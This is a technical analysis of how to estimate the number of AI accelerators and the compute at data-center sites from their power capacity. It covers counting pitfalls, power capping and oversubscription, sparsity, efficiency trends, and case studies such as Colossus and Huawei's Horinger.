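With 64-port switches, a common type in early GB200 clusters, two layers can connect 2,048 GPUs and three can connect 65,536. A full network needs three switch ports per GPU with two layers and five with three, so adding the third layer requires two-thirds more switching equipment per GPU.

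In Vertiv's 576-GPU plan, the equipment outside the main racks uses 208 watts per GPU. If all of it were switches in two layers, a third layer would add at most 139 watts per GPU and raise the IT overhead from 1.11 to 1.19. The real increase is probably smaller. SemiAnalysis's cluster of 20,480 H100s has ten times as many GPUs as two layers of 64-port switches can connect, yet its IT overhead is only 1.09.

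Operators can also connect more GPUs without adding a layer of switches by dividing each GPU's connection among several parallel networks. Chu and colleagues note that clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs typically do this. In their Rubin example, each switch can provide either 72 ports or 144 ports at half the speed. With 144 ports per switch, three layers can connect 746,496 GPUs instead of 93,312.

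Faster connections, however, could raise the IT overhead. According to NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, the Rubin rack has 144 ports to the wider cluster, twice as many as the GB300 rack and at the same speed per port. Because Rubin's server power is higher, an overhead of 1.14 already allows it 55–60% more watts for switches than the GB300, but that is less than the doubling in ports. Unless the switches become more efficient, the true overhead could be higher than 1.14.

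Building the optical parts into the switch matters much less. Chu and colleagues calculate that it cuts transceiver power by about 70%, but networking power by only 10% and total cluster power by about 1%. Their percentages imply that networking takes roughly a tenth of cluster power, which fits an IT overhead of 1.11 or slightly more.

Liquid cooling removes about 85% of the heat from GB200 and GB300 compute trays. Fans remove the rest, and the power they use counts toward server power. Rubin's trays have no fans, which helps explain their lower server overhead. Rubin also loses less power on the way to the chips because its boards receive electricity at 50 volts instead of 12. Delivering 4,800 watts therefore takes 96 amps instead of 400, and the loss in the conductors is about 17 times lower.

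The GPU's own power rating can also depend on the type of server. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the B300, the GPU used in the GB300, describes a rack of four eight-GPU servers that draws about 56 kilowatts, or 1,750 watts per GPU. The GB300 NVL72 draws 1,972 watts per GPU. If the B300 had a TDP of 1,400 watts in the eight-GPU server, only 350 watts per GPU would remain for everything else, so Nvidia probably rates the GPU lower in this server. Chu and colleagues give a range of 1,000 to 1,400 watts for Blackwell GPUs.

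### Counting traps

A correct wattage per unit gives the wrong total if the units being counted are different. Nvidia calls the GB200 module, which has two GPUs, a *superchip*. Each GPU is a package of two *dies*, separate pieces of silicon that work together as one chip. An announcement of "100,000 GB200 chips" could therefore mean a site with 200,000, 100,000 or 50,000 GPUs, depending on whether "chips" refers to superchips, GPUs or dies.

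| What the announcement counts | GPUs | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 50,000 | 105 MW |
| GPUs | 100,000 | 209 MW |
| Superchips | 200,000 | 419 MW |

As at Abilene, the site's power usually settles which is meant. Without a power figure, GPUs are the best default.

Nvidia briefly named its racks by the number of dies instead of GPU packages. In March 2025 it introduced the Rubin rack as the NVL144, after its 144 dies, although the rack would hold 72 GPU packages like its predecessors. Lockwood notes that Nvidia was using the name NVL72 again at CES in January 2026, but documents from 2025 may still use NVL144. An analyst who took "144" as the number of GPUs but used the correct watts per package would count twice as many accelerators as the site's racks hold. Dividing the rack's 220 kilowatts by 144 would give 1,528 watts per "GPU", less than the chip's TDP at either setting.

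Huawei's chips carry a similar risk. Patel, Nishball and Xie estimate that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which works out only if each 910C contains two dies. Counting dies as accelerators would then count each 910C twice.

Racks are an unreliable unit too. A Blackwell rack can hold 32 GPUs in conventional servers, 36 as half of a paired system, or 72 in an NVL72. A hall with 1,000 racks could contain between 32,000 and 72,000 GPUs, or fewer if some racks hold only switches and storage.

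A rack's power supplies can have more capacity than the rack needs. The Rubin rack has four 110-kilowatt power shelves, for a total of 440 kilowatts, but this includes spare capacity, and the rack needs at most about 220 kilowatts. Using 440 kilowatts per rack would halve the estimated number of GPUs.

"All-in" can mean different things even within one article. In its study of training costs, SemiAnalysis uses "all in power draw" for the IT power of the GPUs, processors, network and storage, while its "all-in utility Joules" also include cooling and electrical losses.

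## Rated power and power actually drawn

The conversion assumes that an operator installs accelerators until their rated power, including their share of the surrounding equipment, equals the site's capacity. At 2,093 watts per GPU, a hall with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 47,800 GB200-generation GPUs. A real hall can hold more, because servers rarely draw their full rating and operators can lower the chips' power limits. It can also hold fewer, because operators keep reserves and take time to fill the racks.

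### Training

A server's rated power is usually the sum of its components' maximum power, but the components seldom all reach their maximum at once. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) compares measured power with Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. It combines readings taken every five minutes from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with readings that Sustainable Metal Cloud published for up to 64 servers, taken about every two seconds.

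| Workload | Servers | Average power | Highest reading | Average as share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 13B, a language model | 1 | 7.79 kW | 8.42 kW | 76% |
| Training GPT-3 175B | 64 | 7.67 kW | 8.45 kW | 75% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 70B | 8 | 7.73 kW | 8.73 kW | 76% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 70B | 64 | 5.91 kW | 8.76 kW | 58% |
| Training ResNet, an image classifier | 1 | 5.76 kW | 6.48 kW | 56% |
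| Stress test | 1 | 8.4 kW | – | 82% |
| Idle | 1 | 1.8 kW | – | 18% |

The 64-server Llama run lasted less than two minutes, so its start-up phase probably lowered the average. The highest reading matters more than the average for sizing a hall. An operator who allowed 8.76 kilowatts per server instead of 10.2 could install 16% more servers, though peaks shorter than two seconds might exceed that allowance.

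Most of the gap comes from components other than the GPUs, because the GPUs can draw almost their full rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) reports that H100s rated at 700 watts drew 696 watts in a stress test. If the eight GPUs in the Brookhaven stress test also drew about 700 watts each, the rest of the server drew 2.8 kilowatts, well below the 4.6 kilowatts that the server's rating allows for it.

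Training also makes power draw swing, because the chips calculate in step and then wait for one another. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 64 H100s, the processors' total draw varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, or 21% and 85% of their combined rating. Because the chips' peaks coincide, a training cluster has little power to spare. The same paper cites earlier measurements of about 3% headroom in training and 21% in inference (running finished models for users).

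On Blackwell chips, the draw depends heavily on the software. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested eight-GPU servers with B200s rated at 1,000 watts and B300s rated at 1,100. When training a large image model, the B200s and B300s averaged 93% and 92% of their ratings. On ResNet-50, a smaller model that breaks its work into many short steps, they averaged 58% and 46%. The B300 was much slower than the B200 on ResNet-50, and the researchers suspect either immature software or delays in starting each step. An operator who sized a hall around that low draw could run out of power if a software update raised it. The readings are run averages for one GPU per server, so they don't show short peaks or the power drawn by the whole server.

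*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GB200-generation GPUs. The maximum power of every component in one of its 36-GPU racks adds up to 72.1 kilowatts, but Meta budgeted only 49.2 kilowatts. When Meta ran a language model with each GPU limited to 1,020 watts, the rack typically drew close to that budget, at 68% of the combined maximum.

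A site can draw a lot of power without doing useful work. To protect the grid from sudden swings in demand, Meta runs dummy calculations while the GPUs wait, and these can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU.

### Inference and idling

A language model first reads the whole prompt, which takes heavy calculation, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which mostly moves data in and out of memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts the GPU's draw at 80–90% of TDP in the reading phase and 40–60% in the generating phase. A busy server mixes both phases, so its draw depends on how many requests it is handling.

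*The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of 300 watts for an H100 serving one request at a time and 600 watts for one serving 128 at once. Limited memory can keep a GPU from serving enough requests at once to draw the higher figure. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one B200 running the model Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 chat requests at once, but only 128 when the model reasoned at length, because longer answers take up more memory.

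A fully idle H100 draws 72.5 watts, about 10% of its TDP, according to Vercellino and colleagues. Commercial servers may draw more between requests, since operators can keep them in a more active state to respond faster. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50% of a server's rating, while a hardware architect at a chip maker supported the researchers' assumption of 20%.

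### Power capping

An operator can set a GPU's power limit below its TDP. The chip then runs at a lower clock speed, but its performance falls by less than its power. Ardestani and colleagues estimated the effect on the GB200 by simulating large training runs:

| Limit per GPU | Power saved | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W | 17% | 5% |
| 900 W | 25% | 12% |

Lowering the power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces speed only slightly because memory is as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, and time spent waiting for data from other chips doesn't depend on the limit. At 800 watts, memory speed drops by 15%.

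Meta had to choose a power limit before the chips were widely available, because the limit determined how many to buy. After measuring the installed racks, it raised the limit from the planned 960 watts to 1,020, which made training 2–3% faster.

### Oversubscription

Oversubscription means installing equipment whose combined power allowance exceeds the capacity, in the expectation that it won't all reach peak power at once. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports gains of 9–25% at Google and about 12% in Microsoft Azure. Those systems ran conventional computing, where the operator can slow down less urgent jobs when power runs short.

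*Lit Silicon* (2025) notes that inference offers much more room for oversubscription than training. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a row of racks with a 600 kW limit, using real request traffic from Azure and servers with A100s, the generation before the H100. The row could hold 23 racks by their rating, but 57 before its power draw reached the limit. The 23-rack figure allows about 26 kW per rack. Their simulation of a whole hall implies only 15 kW, which would raise the 23 to 39 and reduce the gain from 148% to 46%. The gain would also shrink if requests surged on all racks at once.

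Meta oversubscribed its training site by 8%. The site has 60 main switchboards. Meta had traditionally planned for 2.5 MW of IT power per switchboard, which would have given 150 MW in total, but here it planned for 2.7 MW each, or 162 MW.

Short overloads are tolerable because circuit breakers don't trip immediately. One of Meta's main switchboards can carry 20% more than its limit for about 45 seconds. Meta's software averages the load over seven seconds and lowers the GPUs' power limits when that average reaches 97% of the equipment's limit.

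### A 100 MW hall

The table shows these methods applied to a hall with 100 MW of IT power. The equipment around each GPU is assumed to still need 893 watts when the GPU's own power limit falls. The FLOP/s column uses 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> per GPU, minus the simulated loss of speed.

| Setting | IT power per GPU | GPUs | Total FLOP/s | Change in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rating, 1,200 W | 2,093 W | 47,800 | 2.39 × 10<sup>20</sup> | – |
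| Limit of 1,000 W | 1,893 W | 52,800 | 2.51 × 10<sup>20</sup> | +5% |
| Limit of 900 W | 1,793 W | 55,800 | 2.45 × 10<sup>20</sup> | +3% |
| Limit of 1,000 W and 8% oversubscription | 1,893 W | 57,100 | 2.71 × 10<sup>20</sup> | +13% |

A 1,000-watt cap allows 11% more GPUs but adds only 5% to computing power. An analyst who multiplied the larger GPU count by the data-sheet speed would get 2.64 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, about 5% too high. The loss of peak speed may be larger, because the cap mainly slows the densest calculations, and training also includes much other work.

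Ardestani and colleagues projected a larger gain of 9% from the same limit. With each GPU running at 95% of its full speed, that gain would require about 15% more GPUs. Saving 200 watts per GPU would free enough power for the extra GPUs only if the equipment around each one uses no more than about 360 watts. Meta's rack budget allows about 400 watts per GPU for this equipment, before counting most of the network, so a gain of 5–7% looks more realistic.

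Meta's actual site has 83,000 GPUs on a nominal 150 MW, or about 55,300 per 100 MW, which is close to the last row of the table. Converting by rated power would give 71,700 GPUs for the whole site, 14% too few.

### Nvidia's claims

Nvidia sells both the chips and the software for managing their power, so its figures are a vendor's claims. At its March 2026 conference, it promoted a design that fits 30% more equipment into a fixed power budget (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On May 31 it presented DSX MaxLPS, a set of software and cooling designs that it said would fit up to 40% more GPUs (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA launches DSX platform to standardize AI factory infrastructure and grid interaction*). The software moves unused power from one rack to another, and the cooling can use warmer water, which leaves more of the site's power for computers.

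NVIDIA reports that in inference tests the system cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts without reducing output, which makes room for 39% more racks. For Rubin it reports a cut from 136 to 101 kilowatts, which makes room for 35% more. The Rubin test started well below the rack's rating of 180 to 220 kilowatts, and NVIDIA doesn't explain why.

These gains apply to inference. NVIDIA acknowledges that racks used mainly for training draw more power, so a site that starts with training can fill fewer of its rack positions at first. According to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure*, the developer Lancium plans to use MaxLPS. If an operator reserved only 90 kilowatts per GB200 rack, an analyst who divided the site's power capacity by the rated 132 kilowatts would undercount its GPUs by about a third.

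### Reserved and unfilled capacity

Operators also leave capacity unused, as a reserve or while they wait for chips. Even a finished site can't use all its power, because racks come in large units that rarely add up to exactly what each switchboard can carry. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this leaves 5–10% of the power at Meta's site unused. More than half of the switchboards had at least 160 kW to spare, while 13% had less than 50 kW. Raising every GPU's power limit to use the surplus would have overloaded the fullest switchboards, and raising only some would have done little for a large training job, where the slowest chips hold back the rest. The power budget allowed 86,000 GPUs, but Meta installed only about 83,000 because of network limits.

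If 10% of the example hall's power were stranded, the hall would hold 43,000 GPUs at full rating instead of 47,800. A half-filled hall would hold 23,900, though its substation and cooling equipment might look the same from outside. The rated conversion is therefore more likely to overcount GPUs at a new site and to undercount them at a full one whose operator manages power closely. Meta's 83,000 GPUs already reflect the stranded power, and the conversion still undercounted them.

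### From yearly electricity use to capacity

*Load factor* is average power divided by peak power over a period. In the hall that Wilkins and colleagues simulated, facility power averaged 0.63 MW and peaked at 0.75 MW, for a load factor of 0.84. The equipment was rated at 1.19 MW. Dividing the average by the load factor gives only the peak draw. To recover the rated capacity, an analyst would have to divide the average by 0.53, the ratio of average power to rated power.

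That share depends on what the servers do. Smith and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculate a server's average power as follows:

**Average power = operational power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)**

Operational power is what the server draws while working, and utilization is its average computing intensity over the year as a share of its maximum. The first scenario for 2030 assumes 80% utilization in training and 20% in inference. The inference figure is lower because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours. A second scenario raises inference utilization and idle power to 30% each. The table sets operational power at 76% of rated power, the highest average that Newkirk and colleagues measured in training.

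| Use | Average power as share of rating | Yearly electricity for 1 GW of rated servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 5.7 TWh |
| Inference | 31% | 2.7 TWh |
| Inference, higher scenario | 44% | 3.8 TWh |

The same servers would use about twice as much electricity for training as for inference. The inference figures are less well supported. Smith and colleagues assumed 40% utilization in their previous report and lowered it after talking to industry experts, but found no measurements to confirm either value. Epoch AI's estimate that AI sites average 60–80% of capacity fits the training figure much better than the inference one.

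Smith and colleagues project that all US data centers will use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. They estimate that data centers use 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, which implies 148 GW of capacity. The same electricity use would imply only 123 GW at 60% and 93 GW at 80%.

The higher inference scenario raises electricity use by 20%, to 782 TWh, with the same equipment, so the required capacity stays at 148 GW and its average use rises from 50% to 60%. An analyst who still divided average power by 50% would get 179 GW and overestimate the number of chips by 20%.

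## From accelerators to FLOP/s: performance per watt across chip generations

The last step of the conversion multiplies the number of accelerators by the FLOP/s of each. Some chips do several times as much computing per watt as others, so a megawatt does not correspond to a fixed number of FLOP/s. The table shows the range at four sites in Epoch AI's database. The figures for xAI's two sites come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*.

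| Site | Computing power | IT power | H100e per MW | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW | 480 | Ascend 910C, some 910B |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 H100e | 340 MW | 810 | H100, H200, some B200 |
| Google Omaha | 199,000 H100e | 237 MW | 840 | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 H100e | 946 MW | 1,180 | B200, B300 |

An analyst who knew only Horinger's 170 MW and applied the ratio from Colossus 2 would estimate 200,000 H100e, about 2.5 times too many.

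### Computing power per watt, chip by chip

The table shows each chip's 8-bit speed divided by the IT power it needs. Speeds are *dense*, meaning without sparsity. An asterisk (*) marks an inferred figure, and a dash marks a missing one.

| Accelerator | 8-bit FLOP/s | IT power | FLOP/s per watt | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.62 × 10<sup>15</sup>* | 700–790 W* | 0.8–0.9 × 10<sup>12</sup>* | 400–450* |
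| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,389 W | 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 720 |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 5.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2,000–2,083 W | 2.4–2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1,210–1,260 |
| Nvidia GB300 (2025) | 5.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2,250 W* | 2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup>* | 1,120* |
| Nvidia Rubin, maximum setting (2026) | 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>* | 3,480–3,590 W* | 4.9–5.0 × 10<sup>12</sup>* | 2,460–2,540* |
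| AMD MI300X (2023) | 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup>* | 1,305–1,485 W* | 1.8–2.0 × 10<sup>12</sup>* | 890–1,010* |
| Google TPU (2026) | 4.9 × 10<sup>15</sup>* | – | 2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>* | 1,410* |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | 940–1,125 W* | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,410–1,610 W* | 0.9–1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>* | 470–540* |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 1.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,780 W* | 0.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>* | 280* |

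*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 16-bit speeds and TDPs for the A100 and the MI300X. The table doubles these speeds to get 8-bit values and multiplies the TDPs by 1.74 to 1.98, the ratios of IT power to TDP for the GB200 and the H100.

The Rubin figure comes from Epoch AI's projection that Nvidia's chips will be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per second. If the projection compares the 950 with Rubin, Rubin performs 35 × 10<sup>15</sup>, and probably half as many 8-bit operations. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly B300s and Rubins, totaling 23 million H100e. At 2.5 H100e per B300 and 8.8 per Rubin, about a fifth of the chips would have to be Rubins, which is plausible for a chip due in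 the second half of the year.

The TPU row's figures for compute per chip and efficiency come from different samples. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined compute of 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e per chip. The efficiency figure comes from the newest building at Omaha, which opened before those chips shipped.

A newer chip isn't always more efficient by this measure. The GB300 draws more power than the GB200 but is no faster at 8 bits, so its 8-bit performance per watt is 7–11% lower. Huawei's 950DT is slower than the 910C it follows. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank the chip's two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably because larger dies are more likely to contain defects.

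### The sparsity trap

NVIDIA's data sheets normally give the speed with sparsity, which is double the dense speed. For the H100, they list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The chip's 16-bit speed with sparsity equals its dense 8-bit speed, so a figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second may be either.

If an analyst uses sparse speeds for every chip, the error cancels out in the conversion to H100e. Mixing sparse and dense speeds causes an error that doesn't cancel. Dividing the GB200's advertised sparse speed of 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by the H100's dense speed gives 5.1 H100e per GPU instead of 2.5. A GB200 site would then appear to have about 2,430–2,530 H100e per megawatt, almost exactly what a Rubin site should have, so the result would look reasonable to an analyst who doesn't know which chip the site uses.

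Halving a figure that is already dense understates a chip's compute. The Ascend 910C performs about 752 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and twice that at 8 bits, so it counts as 0.76 H100e. Halving its speed by mistake would give 0.38. A chip's dense 8-bit speed is usually twice its dense 16-bit speed, so if the ratio is four, the 8-bit figure probably includes sparsity.

### How fast efficiency improves

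Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) is the standard estimate of the trend. It covers leading GPUs and TPUs and measures 16-bit operations per watt on *tensor cores*, circuits built to multiply the large grids of numbers AI models use. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years. The analysis did not yet include Blackwell, and its most efficient chips were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at up to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Epoch AI's overview page *AI energy use*, which lists work from as late as September 2026, still gives roughly 40%.

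Nvidia's own chips have improved more slowly than that at 16 bits. The figures that Blablová and Rahman list are per watt of TDP:

| Chip | Year | 16-bit FLOP/s per watt of TDP |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.42 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.41 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.08 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

From the V100 to the B200, performance per watt grew 5.4-fold in seven years, or 27% a year, doubling about every three years. This rate differs from Epoch AI's trend, probably in part because that trend covers leading chips from several makers, and in 2024 Meta's chip was 50% more efficient than the H100.

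The 40% trend also seems high for a fixed number format when compared with the growth in speed per chip. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) finds that 16-bit speed per chip has grown by 36% a year. Chips also draw more power than they used to, so speed per watt should have grown by less than 36%. The 40% trend can be higher only if it is based on different chips or includes some of the gain from tensor cores, which Rahman treats as an additional improvement.

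Growth in computing per watt can also be estimated from prices. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36–66%. In a separate analysis, it finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. If both are right, computing per watt has also grown by about 49% a year. However, the price analysis counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost to procure, so a shift toward those chips raises computing per dollar without necessarily raising computing per watt. Computing per dollar also grew unevenly, hardly rising until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

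The best measure for converting a site's power into compute is 8-bit performance per watt of IT power. Based on the chip table, this rose 3.4- to 3.5-fold from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, or 36–37% a year. That is close to Epoch AI's 40%, but it depends on Rubin's inferred performance. The gain from the H100 to the GB200 was 30–32% a year. An analyst could reasonably assume 30–40% annual growth for a mixture of future chips, then switch to actual specifications once the chip is known.

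### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors generally use less energy per switch, and more of them fit on a die. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimeter with the process used for Rubin. The best process in mass production at the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits 113 million. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines it would need to catch up, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly two-to-one lead in density through 2030.

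**Larger packages.** A single logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so chip designers now join several in one package. This raises the speed of each accelerator much more than its speed per watt, because each added die needs power too. Huawei's 910C has twice the speed of the 910B but 1.75 times the TDP, an efficiency gain of only 14%. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, and Nvidia's Feynman chip, expected that year, will reportedly also stack logic dies. Watts per accelerator will therefore probably keep rising, and the number of accelerators per megawatt will fall even as computing power per megawatt rises.

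Rubin performs about 2.7 times as many 8-bit operations per watt of TDP as the H100. The ratio of IT power to TDP has also fallen, which contributes another factor of about 1.3. Together, these changes increase performance per watt of IT power 3.4- to 3.5-fold, and the chips account for most of the improvement.

**Lower precision.** Multiplying two short numbers takes fewer transistors than multiplying two long ones, and moving them takes less energy. A chip can therefore do more operations per second with the same power if the numbers have fewer bits. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations per second by the number of bits. Applied to the B300, the correction shows how much of the gain comes from shorter numbers alone:

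| Number format | Operations per second | Operations × bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 8-bit | 5.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 4-bit | 13.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed and changes nothing else. Going from 8 to 4 bits multiplies the speed by 2.7. Shorter numbers alone would explain only a doubling, so Nvidia must have given 4-bit arithmetic extra capacity on this chip.

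Comparing the V100's 16-bit speed per watt with the B300's 4-bit speed per watt gives a 27-fold improvement in eight years. Speed per watt improved fivefold at constant precision, and the remaining factor of 5.4 comes from replacing 16-bit numbers with 4-bit ones.

Lower precision helps only if the model still works well with it. Epoch AI thinks inference is more likely to use 4-bit integers than the 8-bit format it uses in its estimates. A company can validly state a site's capacity in 4-bit operations, but dividing that figure by the H100's 8-bit speed overstates the site's H100 equivalents. A B300, for example, would count as 6.8 H100e instead of 2.5.

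### What explains the four sites

Horinger has few H100e per megawatt because its chips are inefficient. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were running there. The site's 170 MW works out to about 1,500 watts per chip, in the middle of the range for the 910C. Counting every chip as a 910C, at 0.76 H100e each, gives roughly 500 H100e per megawatt, and the 910Bs lower this slightly.

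The 170 MW figure is an adjusted one. Cottier and Bye's cooling model gives 286 MW for four buildings, one of which isn't running yet. Epoch AI lists 216 MW for the same four, which is 286 MW multiplied by the 76% of rack space it assumes is in use. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the site today. If 170 MW is right, the site has 210 to 830 H100e per megawatt, well below Colossus 2 even at the top of the range.

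Colossus 1 averages 810 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, but that figure combines two chip generations with different ratios. The first 200,000 GPUs were H100s and H200s, which Epoch AI counts as equal in computing power. They need 278 MW, or 720 H100e per megawatt. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 B200s, which need 62 MW and provide another 76,000 H100e, or about 1,230 per megawatt.

Performance per watt varies even more among the buildings at Omaha. Epoch AI assigns each building the same 79 MW of IT power, but the newer ones have much more computing power.

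| Omaha building | Opens | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

Epoch AI's projections for buildings 4 and 5 must assume future TPUs, not listed in the site's record, that are respectively 2.7 and 3.6 times as efficient as building 3's chips. The newest TPU in the record is the v7, and building 3, which should contain many of the most efficient chips available in mid-2026, reaches only 1,410 H100e per megawatt. If buildings 4 and 5 matched that efficiency, the campus would have about 420,000 H100e in 2028 instead of the projected 904,000.

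That is a fast rate of improvement. If building 3's efficiency grew by 40% a year until each new building opened, the campus would reach about 610,000 H100e, well below 904,000. The 904,000 figure is more a forecast about Google's next chips than an estimate of how much compute 395 MW can support, so it shouldn't be used to calibrate a conversion from power to compute.

Colossus 2 has the highest ratio of the four because its GPUs, about 440,000 in total, are all Blackwells. At 946 MW, each GPU accounts for 2,150 watts of IT power, which is between the figures for the GB200 and the GB300. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher total of 1.5 million H100e. Dividing this by the 946 MW in the August record would give almost 1,600 H100e per megawatt, more than any Blackwell rack delivers. The newer total probably corresponds to a higher power figure, so the two shouldn't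 be combined.

Some of these ratios are stronger evidence than others. For Colossus 2, a stock-market filing gives both the number of GPUs and their power. For Horinger and Omaha, Epoch AI inferred which chips are installed, so the ratios mostly reflect its assumptions about them.

### CloudMatrix 384: more output for much more power

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Patel and colleagues compare its CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 at 16 bits:

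| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Dense 16-bit FLOP/s | 300 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 180 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.7 |
| Server power | 541 kW | 132 kW | 4.1 |
| FLOP/s per watt | 0.55 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.36 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.41 |

A Huawei CloudMatrix system is faster than an Nvidia NVL72 rack, but it uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation. With 100 MW of server power, an operator could run about 185 CloudMatrix systems or 758 NVL72 racks, and the NVL72 racks would provide 2.5 times as much compute.

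Patel and colleagues argue that this is a sensible choice in China, where electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce. Since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. But power is a poor basis for comparing the two countries' AI capacity, because an American data center may have 2.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one with equal megawatts, or more if the American site has newer chips.

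The difference may soon grow. Horinger's next building is due in early 2028 with room for 100,000 Ascend 950 chips. Again assuming that 76% of the space is in use, Epoch AI projects that the building will add 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or about 270 H100e per megawatt, just over half the current ratio. The forecast is based on 8-bit speed, which is the 950DT's weak point, although its memory is faster than the 910C's.

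### Guessing which chips a site has

When a site's chips aren't public, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner bought about one quarter before the site opened. For a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of TPU v6e and v7. Cottier and Bye used a four-month lag for Horinger.

The result can depend heavily on the opening date. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of worldwide spending on Nvidia's main chips, in billions of 2025 dollars.

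| Chips sold in | Site opens in | H100 and H200 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | 23.0 | – | – |
| Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | 19.6 | 7.7 | – |
| Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | 8.7 | 19.8 | – |
| Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 9.4 |
| Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | 3.3 | 13.0 | 23.4 |
| Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | 0.6 | 15.5 | 32.0 |

If a site with 100 MW of IT power opened in early 2025 and the lag is one quarter, its most likely chip is the H100, and it has about 72,000 H100e. If it opened three months later, the most likely chip is the GB200, and the same power supports 121,000–126,000 H100e. An error of one quarter in the opening date or the lag could therefore change the estimate by about 70%. This risk was much smaller a year later, because the GB200 and GB300 have similar efficiency.

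Epoch AI uses each owner's purchases instead of these worldwide totals, which is more accurate when companies buy different chips. But it bases some of its purchase estimates on data centers. Its estimate of the chips xAI owns comes mainly from xAI's sites, and its estimate for Amazon comes partly from Amazon's sites. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI infers a site's chips using only the ownership data that doesn't come from data centers.

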